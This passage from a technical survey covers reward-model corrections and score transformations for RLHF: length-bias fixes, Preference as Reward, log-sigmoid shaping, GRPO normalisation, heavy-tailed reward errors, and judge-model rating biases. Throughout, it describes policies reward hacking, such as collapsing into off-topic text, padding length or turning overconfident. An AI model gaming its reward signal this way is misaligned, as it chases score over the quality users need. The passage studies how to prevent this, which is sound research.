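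On test data in which people chose the longer response 58% of the time, FiMi-RM became less accurate on those pairs, more accurate on the rest and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss is not a real degradation, since a model that ranked purely by length would get all of those pairs right. That is a fair point, but if some of the longer responses won because they were more complete, part of the lost accuracy is a real loss in judging quality, and we can't tell from the labels how much. The small network's only input is length, so FiMi-RM captures the shape of the average bias but applies the same correction to a question about a visa application as to a trivia question. Its penalty also uses correlation within a batch, so shifting offsets could satisfy it, as they could in *ODIN*.

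### Corrections that shift the problem to another attribute

Even a well-judged correction for length can make a policy worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on a public reward model's scores, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but they also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results held steady. Confidence and accuracy did not change without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

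Lamparth and colleagues' explanation for this is that the policy can no longer gain reward through length, so training pushes it towards other attributes that correlate with reward. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since a policy that has to be brief can save tokens by dropping caveats. The main experiment tested only two penalty strengths, so it doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would have the same effect.

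Lamparth and colleagues prove that the usual tests on a fixed set of responses can give identical results for a correction that works, one that shifts the optimisation pressure elsewhere and one that removes real quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The policy may write responses unlike any in the set, such as short, confident and false ones, and the damage appears only in those. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, by best-of-N sampling or training, and then measuring correctness together with changes in length, confidence and flattery.

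### Attributes that nobody has named

That check still requires a list of attributes. Subtracting a prediction, adding a separate output and rewarding honest confidence all require someone to first notice length, lists or confidence and find a way to measure it. Huang and colleagues' regression worked for formatting once they counted headings, lists and bold phrases, and it raised average accuracy by 1.86 points, but they could not have used it to discover that formatting mattered.

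The augmented examples and the paraphrase penalty don't require a list of unwanted attributes. Crome's training didn't single out misplaced punctuation or irrelevant code, yet with the larger Gemma model Crome beat Liu and colleagues' method on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit in *reWordBench*. This is the best evidence here that training can weaken the effect of attributes nobody has identified. But the result doesn't show which attributes affected the score or which still do, and *reWordBench* only tests edits that researchers thought of.

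Liu and colleagues note that preferences between two responses under an unrelated prompt can help estimate how much artifacts count, which suggests a way to search for them. A developer can score thousands of response pairs under questions that neither response answers. A large score gap there can't come from how well a response meets the request, so the pairs with the largest gaps are worth reading. If the higher-scoring responses tend to open with "Great question!" or end with a summary, the developer can check that candidate with an edit test on real prompts. A language model could also propose candidates from the same pairs, and the edit test would rule out the wrong ones. Some attributes may affect the score only on one kind of request, as the boxed answer might in mathematics. To find those, the developer would need to draw the unrelated questions from the same subject.

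## Rescaling scores before they train a policy

A developer can't correct a score for an undiscovered attribute, but can limit how much a policy gains from it. Developers usually pass every score through a formula before using it to train the policy, so that very high scores earn little extra reward. Whether the run succeeds can depend on which formula they choose.

### How a gap turns into odds

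Policy training maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any one prompt, the best policy under this objective follows an exact formula. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability under the starting model. Moving a tiny amount of probability from response 2 to response 1 changes the objective, per unit moved, by

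$$\left(r_1 - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}\right) - \left(r_2 - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right)$$

At the best policy no such move helps, so this expression is zero for every pair of responses. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\lambda}\right)$$

The best policy therefore weights each response by the exponential of its score divided by $\lambda$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 2 between two scores multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by 7.4, and a gap of 4 multiplies them by 55. An offset shared by all of a prompt's scores cancels and has no effect on the policy.

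Even a score that measures the user's preference exactly may not produce the policy the user would like best. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, imagine a starting model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the true gap of 1 raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, because the penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model. Inflating the gap to 3 raises the share to 69%. With only two responses, this is the same as dividing $\lambda$ by three, and it carries the same risk of reward hacking.

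Real training rarely reaches the best policy. With $\lambda = 0.005$, a value used in one of the experiments below, a gap of only 0.1 would multiply the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Developers stop training long before that, so the formula shows which way and how hard the scores push the policy, but not where a given run will end.

### Levelling off above a reference answer

Wang and colleagues derive their transformation from the goal of training a policy whose responses are distributed like the starting model's good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)$ times the probability that $y$ is good. With $\lambda = 1$, the exponential formula gives exactly this policy if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that $y$ is good.

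They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model supplies that probability, so the new reward is

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a judge prefers one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their scores are 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference, and with $\lambda = 1$ the gap of 2.31 multiplies the odds of the second response by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between the two responses, and that the reward model probably can't reliably distinguish them.

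The next table shows the log-sigmoid at several distances from the reference, with the plain sigmoid for later comparison.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

The log-sigmoid falls almost one-for-one with the raw score far below the reference and soon levels off above it. Improving a bad answer therefore raises the training reward more than improving a good one.

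Without centring, each prompt's arbitrary offset would determine the quality at which the log-sigmoid levels off. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues scored 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile as the reference. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw scores. Centring without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the exponential formula predicts.

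The logarithm also changes the effect of adding two rewards, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In the earlier example, a response with win rates of 90% and 90% on two properties tied with one at 45% and 99%. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so with $\lambda = 1$, training now favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that it is good on both counts. They are not independent when a single flaw affects both. For example, a wrong dose makes an answer both unhelpful and harmful, so the product counts that flaw twice.

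Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on half of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 policy with many different KL coefficients. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They also relied less on two shortcuts, writing lists and telling people to consult a professional. When helpfulness and harmlessness were combined, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. Summing transformed scores produced more wins than summing raw scores, both in policy training and in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N sampling trains no policy that could drift into reward hacking, so its result is good evidence for the "and" effect itself.

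The transformation assumes that improvements above the reference are worth little, which the developer decides without support from the labels. It also depends on the size of the gaps. If every gap is twice as large as it should be, the curve levels off too early, so a temperature correction should come first.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid and average over $M$ reference responses from the starting model:

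$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The method is called Preference as Reward (PAR) because each term is the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference.

Two design principles led to this formula. First, the reward should be bounded. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make this prediction unstable and the policy's updates too large. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. The policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the references, so its centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

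The main comparison trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The length-controlled win rate in the table is against the starting model. MT-Bench grades answers in two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

| Method | What it does | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
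| Starting model | No policy training | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | Nothing | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | Cuts scores off one running standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| ODIN | Uses only the quality output | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| L2 penalty | Regularises the reward model in training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
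| Log-sigmoid | Centres on the 85th percentile and levels off above it | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min–max | Rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | Averages the sigmoid of centred scores | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means that the policy has collapsed. One policy trained on raw scores produced text about "enchanting architectural mosaics" when asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace. The table therefore mainly shows which methods prevented a collapse in this setting. ODIN's failure is striking because its policy wrote the longest responses, even though the method is meant to remove length from the score.

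When Fu and colleagues continued training with the three best methods for a second pass, the win rates of min–max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed fairly high and stable. PAR worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

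Further tests used Anthropic's helpfulness data, four base models and several training algorithms. With PPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed completely on raw scores but remained stable with PAR, while Qwen didn't collapse with either. PAR's gains were smaller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. On a Llama model trained with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

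### Whether the bound explains the result

Fu and colleagues directly tested the effect of bounding the reward by capping the raw score at fixed values, such as 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking. However, the policy trained with clipping, which also bounds the reward, collapsed.

Clipping probably failed because its limits move. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, an upper limit one standard deviation above the mean is 3. Once training has raised the average to 6, with the same standard deviation, the limit is 7, and the policy can receive rewards above 3 that clipping previously prevented. Min–max scaling has moving limits too, but a running minimum and maximum can only move apart. As the range widens, each raw point adds less to the scaled reward. It adds 0.20 when the range is 5 points and 0.10 when the range is 10.

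Other results also suggest that boundedness is not the full explanation. A sigmoid shifted to the right is bounded, but the policy still hacked it later in training. WARM puts no limit on the score, yet the policy did not hack it during the first pass. A bound also does little to restrict the best policy when the KL coefficient is small. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the best policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to $e^{B/\lambda}$. PAR has a range of 1 and the experiment used $\lambda = 0.005$, so the factor can reach $e^{200}$. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that a cap alone is not enough and that the shape of the reward below the cap matters.

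Part of the effect may come from scale alone. Min–max scaling and PAR both compress scores into a range of width 1, which gives the KL penalty more weight at the same coefficient. Standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1, so they spread over several points. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient for raw scores from 0.01 to 0.1, which also reduced reward hacking. The smaller gains under GRPO fit this explanation, because GRPO divides out the common scale of the rewards, but they fit the critic explanation equally well.

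Scale may also help explain why the log-sigmoid did worse here than in its own paper. It keeps the full size of differences below the reference, so the KL penalty gets no extra weight there. Wang and colleagues compared raw and transformed scores over a range of KL coefficients, which is the fairer test, whereas Fu and colleagues list a single low coefficient for their comparison. The models and data also differ, so the two papers don't show which curve is better.

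A more convincing explanation than boundedness is that PAR adds less reward for further score increases where the reward model becomes unreliable. The reward model's preference for the policy's responses over the reference responses tracked an outside judge's win rates up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.39, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore slows the policy's move into the unreliable range without preventing it, which fits the finding that it mainly gives developers more time to stop training.

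### Dividing by the spread within a group

GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, and training makes responses with positive advantages more probable:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a group contains two responses that score 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and 1, ignoring the small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. Scores of 0 and 1 give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. In larger groups, the division preserves the relative spacing of the scores but not the overall size of their differences.

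According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracting the mean leaves the training objective unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the division is meant to make advantages comparable across prompts whose rewards have different ranges. Dividing would undo the fourfold distortion in the earlier example, where careful doctors labelled the medical prompts and hurried readers labelled the poetry.

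But the division also removes justified differences. A group with a dangerous overdose gets as strong an update as a group with a clumsy sentence. A developer who paid annotators to state what each improvement is worth would lose the comparison between prompts that those values provide.

Dividing by a small spread also enlarges noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus a random error. If the responses are almost equally good, most of the spread is error, and the division turns it into full-sized advantages. In an experiment with a Bradley–Terry style reward, omitting the division improved the quality and variety of the responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, omitting it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update, which doubles if the variance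 of the rewards halves while the noise level stays the same.

How much dividing by a group's standard deviation can distort training depends on the form of the reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response is correct and 0.50 if four are, so the division changes the relative weight of such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), by contrast, describes recommendation lists scored by the share of people who named an item. If one list contains an item that only 1 of 40 people named and the other lists contain nothing relevant, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One such run diverged. In another setup, training with this reward worked and the division helped, so the paper treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the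 whole batch instead avoids this amplification.

When a system outputs probabilities, the division can make training aim for the wrong ones. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting agents on rewards that are highest on average when the agent reports its honest probability. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and their quality fell, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. In a small test in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), however, dropping the division made little difference to a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The runs lasted only 80 steps and used right-or-wrong rewards, for which the effect should be smallest in theory.

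### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar and colleagues discard the size of the score in their method, InfAlign, which trains the policy on the calibrated reward described earlier. For each training prompt, they draw 100 responses from the starting model and score them once. The reward for the policy's response is the share of those 100 that it outscores.

Like PAR, the calibrated reward compares a response with references from the starting model and averages the results. PAR counts a narrow win as slightly more than half and a clear win as nearly one, whereas the calibrated reward counts every win as one. Multiplying all of PAR's score gaps by a huge number would turn it into the calibrated reward. Any increasing transformation of the raw scores leaves the calibrated reward unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the reward model's gaps are too large, too small or unevenly stretched.

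The drawback is that a response that barely beats all 100 references earns the same reward as one that beats them by ten points. The estimate is also coarse. With 100 references, there is a 95% chance that all calibrated rewards for a prompt are within 0.14 of their exact values, and getting within 0.05 with the same probability would take about 740 references. The scoring step took about 29% of total training time in the experiments.

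Under a KL penalty, the calibrated reward is the right one for maximising how often the policy's responses outscore the starting model's on the reward model. If users will see the best of several samples, an occasional excellent answer is worth more than steady good ones, so Balashankar and colleagues apply a second transformation to the calibrated reward $u$. For the best of four samples, $e^{10u}$ works well, making the step from 0.9 to 1.0 worth about 55 times as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.6. For safety, they consider an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst response. In that case, $-e^{-10u}$ puts nearly all the weight on improving the lowest-ranked responses.

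Compared with the best competing method, these rewards raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, and the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness. A larger reward model judged the comparisons, so the gains might have been smaller with human judges. Without the second transformation, InfAlign performed about as well as GRPO on the ordinary win rate.

Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then moved it to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Exact calibration can't explain this, since it never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The improvement must come from something else, such as ties or training a separate model to predict the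 calibrated scores.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Every method that flattens scores also weakens the signal that the policy learns from. Razin and colleagues measure that signal by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among responses that the current policy is likely to write to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

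A policy with only two possible responses shows why variance matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the better response and $\Delta$ the gap between the scores. If training adjusts the log-odds of choosing the better response, then

$$\text{slope of the average score} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{reward variance} = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

If the policy is equally likely to produce either response, a gap of 2 gives a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.025. Both reward models rank the responses correctly, but the policy initially learns a twentieth as fast from the second. The slope is also small if the better response is rare. If its probability is one in a thousand, a gap of 2 gives a slope of only 0.002. One policy can therefore learn quickly and another slowly from the same reward model, depending on how often each already produces the better response.

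Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow compared with training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, so real training times may differ.

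Multiplying the scores by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but this alone doesn't solve the problem, because it enlarges errors as much as real differences and weakens the KL penalty. It helps to use a reward model that separates good responses from bad ones more clearly relative to its errors.

A badly chosen reference can create the same problem. Suppose two of the policy's responses score 4 and 6 points below a very good reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.016, so the policy barely learns which is better. The log-sigmoid keeps a gap of 1.98. PAR therefore needs references near the policy's own level. Rank calibration has the opposite weakness, because it gives the starting model's responses about the same variance (1/12) on every prompt, even when they are all equally good.

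### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to protect the policy from errors in the score, but it increases very little when a rare response becomes slightly less rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this seriously weakens the protection.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain nonsense phrase once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000 points above average. A policy that writes the phrase once in a thousand responses raises its average score by 10 points without improving quality. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006, because 999 of every 1,000 responses are unchanged.

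This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If scores follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-million response is only about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and a policy that writes it once in a thousand responses raises the average score by only about 0.005 standard deviations. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from errors and not from true quality, that policy may be no better than the starting model. If quality and errors are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

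Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little gain for so much divergence. These reward models therefore don't seem to have the heavy-tail problem, but light-tailed scores don't guarantee that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that they aren't. Fu and colleagues' policies could easily have collapsed because of ordinary errors that grew as the responses changed.

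Bounding the reward for each response rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but bounding only the average over many responses still lets the policy reach a high average through rare extremes. Min–max scaling bounds each score, but one outlier can shrink the differences between all the others. If scores normally range from 0 to 10 and one faulty response scores 1,000, a real gap of 5 points scales to 0.005 instead of 0.5 for the rest of the run.

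### Choosing a transformation

If tests show that a score measures preference strength well, it is best to keep its shape and tune the KL coefficient. Otherwise, the developer should try each candidate rescaling with several KL coefficients and compare the resulting policies at the same distance from the starting model.

| Transformation | What it discards | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one value per prompt | The prompt's offset | Before any curved transformation or fixed cap |
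| Dividing all scores by one constant | The common scale | To put several reward models on the same footing |
| Fixed cap on centred scores | All differences above the cap | When tests show where the scores stop being reliable |
| Running standardisation or clipping | The fixed level and scale of the scores, and with clipping the extremes | To steady the size of updates, with separate protection against reward hacking |
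| Min–max scaling | The common scale, increasingly as the range widens | In short runs without extreme scores |
| Log-sigmoid of centred scores | Most differences above the reference | When a response must be acceptable on several properties at once |
| Preference as Reward | Most differences far above or far below the references | With PPO or another method that has a critic, and references near the policy's level |
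| Division by the group's standard deviation | How much one prompt's differences matter compared with another's | With right-or-wrong rewards, or when spreads differ for reasons unrelated to the target |
| Rank among the starting model's responses | The size of every gap | When only the order is trustworthy and the target is the win rate |

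## Applying the same checks to judge models, step scorers and other learned signals

Developers can apply these rescalings to any number, including rewards that don't come from a preference-trained reward model. For example, a language model may rate an answer, check it against a list of criteria or score each step of a solution. Older reinforcement learning research, much of it on games and simulated robots, used learned rewards to train agents to copy an expert or to explore.

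| Signal | Target quantity | What else its size reflects | Test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's rating | Quality on a described scale | Favourite numbers, the form of the scale, the judge's certainty | Reverse the scale and rate again | Average over the grades and over both directions |
| Rubric total | Share of the important requirements met | Easy criteria, the weights of penalties | Score an empty answer and one with a single fatal error | Make the essential criterion a condition |
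| Step score | Correctness, chance of success or progress | How able the model that finishes the solution is | Finish partial solutions many times and count successes | Choose one meaning and refit for the current policy |
| Imitation reward | Likeness to an expert | Length of the episode | Replace the reward with a constant | Learn a reward for the time after the episode ends |
| Curiosity bonus | Novelty | Randomness | Show the agent the same random source repeatedly | Predict something that isn't random |

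### Ratings that bunch and change

A judge model reads an instruction, a request and an answer, then writes a grade such as 4 out of 5. The instruction describes what the grades mean, so a grade should have the zero point that preference labels lack, though this depends on how the judge uses the scale.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent grade in 70% to 80% of the repeats, and others in 40% to 50%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the judges nearly always gave chosen responses high grades, often above 8, and some strong judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

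This bunching produces ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the chosen response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. The finer scale turned some ties into correct orderings and others into errors. In policy training, if a judge gives all eight responses in a group the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

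### One grade or an average over grades

Before a judge model outputs a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade. Keeping only the most probable grade discards the rest of this distribution. In the invented example below, both answers receive an 8, but the remaining probability is mostly on lower grades for one answer and on higher grades for the other.

| Answer | Probabilities | Most probable grade | Weighted average |
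|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on 8, 40% on 9 | 8 | 8.4 |
| B | 60% on 8, 40% on 5 | 8 | 6.8 |

The weighted average multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results. It needs only one run of the judge and gives the same number whenever the probabilities are the same. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the most probable grade across four judges, several prompt formats and two benchmarks. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With a small Llama judge rating RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, accuracy was 72.2% for the most probable grade and 79.3% for the average. The most probable grades tied in 35% of the pairs, and the average picked the right response in 69% of those ties.

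The average was less useful when the judge wrote out its reasoning before grading. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench fell to 72.7%, and the spread of its probabilities fell by about 40%. Wang and the other researchers suggest that following one line of reasoning removes the judge's initial uncertainty. Reasoning helped most of the judges when they had to pick the better of two responses directly, so a developer should test both formats.

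The average also mixes quality with certainty. If a judge puts 70% probability on a 9 and spreads the other 30% evenly over all nine grades, the average is 7.8, which is lower than the 8.0 for an answer the judge is certain deserves an 8. The first answer may be better but harder to assess, and a policy trained on the average would learn to avoid such answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can share a most probable grade, which is a good argument for using the average. But they can also share an average, since full certainty in a 5 and an even split between 1 and 9 both give 5. A developer who cares about this difference should also record the spread, and send answers with a wide spread to a second judge or a person.

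Another common score is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes" when asked "Is this response good?" *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of all "yes" tokens by the combined probability of all "yes" and "no" tokens, and notes that a single sampled verdict loses most of the ranking information. Girrbach and colleagues found that this probability ordered pairs at least as well as ratings on a ten-point scale but tracked graded quality much less closely, because most values were close to 0 or 1. This makes sense, since an adequate answer and an excellent one can both score close to 1. The score is therefore more plausible as an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct than as a measure of how good it is, and a calibration curve can test the accuracy of that estimate.

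### The scale itself changes the rating

Changing the numbers on a grading scale can change the judgement, even though the grades may look like mere labels for descriptions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 people and six judge models to rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average model ratings was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10. The models' ratings were consistent across scales for tasks such as comparing the meanings of sentences, but less so for open-ended answers and summaries.

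The five-point scale is a reasonable default, but the best range varies with the judge and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, with small judge models. Each range agreed best with human rankings in at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing the range using held-out human ratings worked better on new data than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

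Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested more directly whether judges follow the descriptions. They reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A rating $s$ on the reversed scale becomes $6-s$ on the original one. Judges also vary when they rate the same text twice, so the test subtracts that ordinary variation:

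$$\text{excess disagreement} = \text{agreement on repeating} - \text{agreement after reversal}$$

On news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B repeated its rating in 97.7% of cases but matched it in only 80.8% after the reversal, an excess of 16.9 points. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had a similar match rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but repeated its rating in only 86.2% of cases, so its excess was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the excess was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. For six of the seven judges, the excess was smallest when they checked whether a summary agreed with its source, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that checkable criteria may tie a judge more closely to the description.

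Their correction is to have the judge rate each answer on both the original scale and a reversed one, convert the reversed rating back, and average the two. This raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04, and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on pairs with a known better answer. Part of the improvement over a single rating may come from having two ratings, which breaks ties. The method also requires twice as many ratings and can't restore information that the judge never used. For example, if a judge always writes 4, its reversed rating converts to 2, so every answer averages 3.

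Another correction takes fewer resources and targets the judge's bias toward certain numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) first ask the judge for random numbers from the rating scale. If the scale has five grades, each should come up 20% of the time. If the judge picks 3 40% of the time, the method at full strength halves the weight of 3 in later ratings, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

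When the request for random numbers included the task description, the average rank correlation with human judgements of sentence similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.72 across five judges. Most of this gain came from one Llama judge, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four rose from an average of 0.75 to 0.78. For the helpfulness of language-model answers, the average rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The correction seems most useful for a judge that gives the same few ratings most of the time, and some human ratings are needed to set the correction's strength.

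### Training a distribution over ordered grades

A developer can also train a reward model to output a distribution over grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a language model and reads its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the distribution of a response's quality. Ordinary preference labels are enough to train it, because two such distributions imply a probability that one response has the higher grade:

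$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

For each grade $s$ of the chosen response, the inner sum gives the chance that the rejected one has a lower grade. Training raises the total. In use, the score is the average of the grades, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most probable grade instead lowered benchmark performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

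Scores between 1 and 9 look more meaningful than unbounded ones, but preference labels still don't determine the gaps. If 75% of readers choose A over B, each of these solutions fits that rate exactly and has the same loss:

| Grades of A | Grade of B | Chance that A beats B | Average of A minus average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on 6, 25% on 4 | 5 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 75% on 9, 25% on 1 | 5 | 75% | 2.00 |
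| 75% on 6, 25% on 1 | 5 | 75% | −0.25 |

In the last row, A usually wins but has the lower average. A single label per pair doesn't determine the gap between two grades, just as it doesn't for Bradley–Terry scores, so grades of 6 and 5 fit the label as well as 9 and 1. The paper's analysis shows that training tends to push chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. This helps separate responses, but the size of the resulting gap is weak evidence of how much better one is.

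The paper therefore adds labels that mark each response as bad, normal or good, and trains the model to put its probability on grades 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench responses sorted into these three levels, calibration error was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels. This improvement is unsurprising because the test uses the same three levels as the training, but it shows that a few absolute labels can give the scale fixed points. Accuracy on pairs rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, a drop the paper attributes to rough quality labels written partly by AI.

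When the target is the range of opinion in a population, developers can train a judge to match the distribution of human ratings instead of one agreed grade, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) does. A wide distribution then represents disagreement between people, which they should keep separate from the judge's uncertainty about a single answer.

### Rubrics: many small verdicts in one reward

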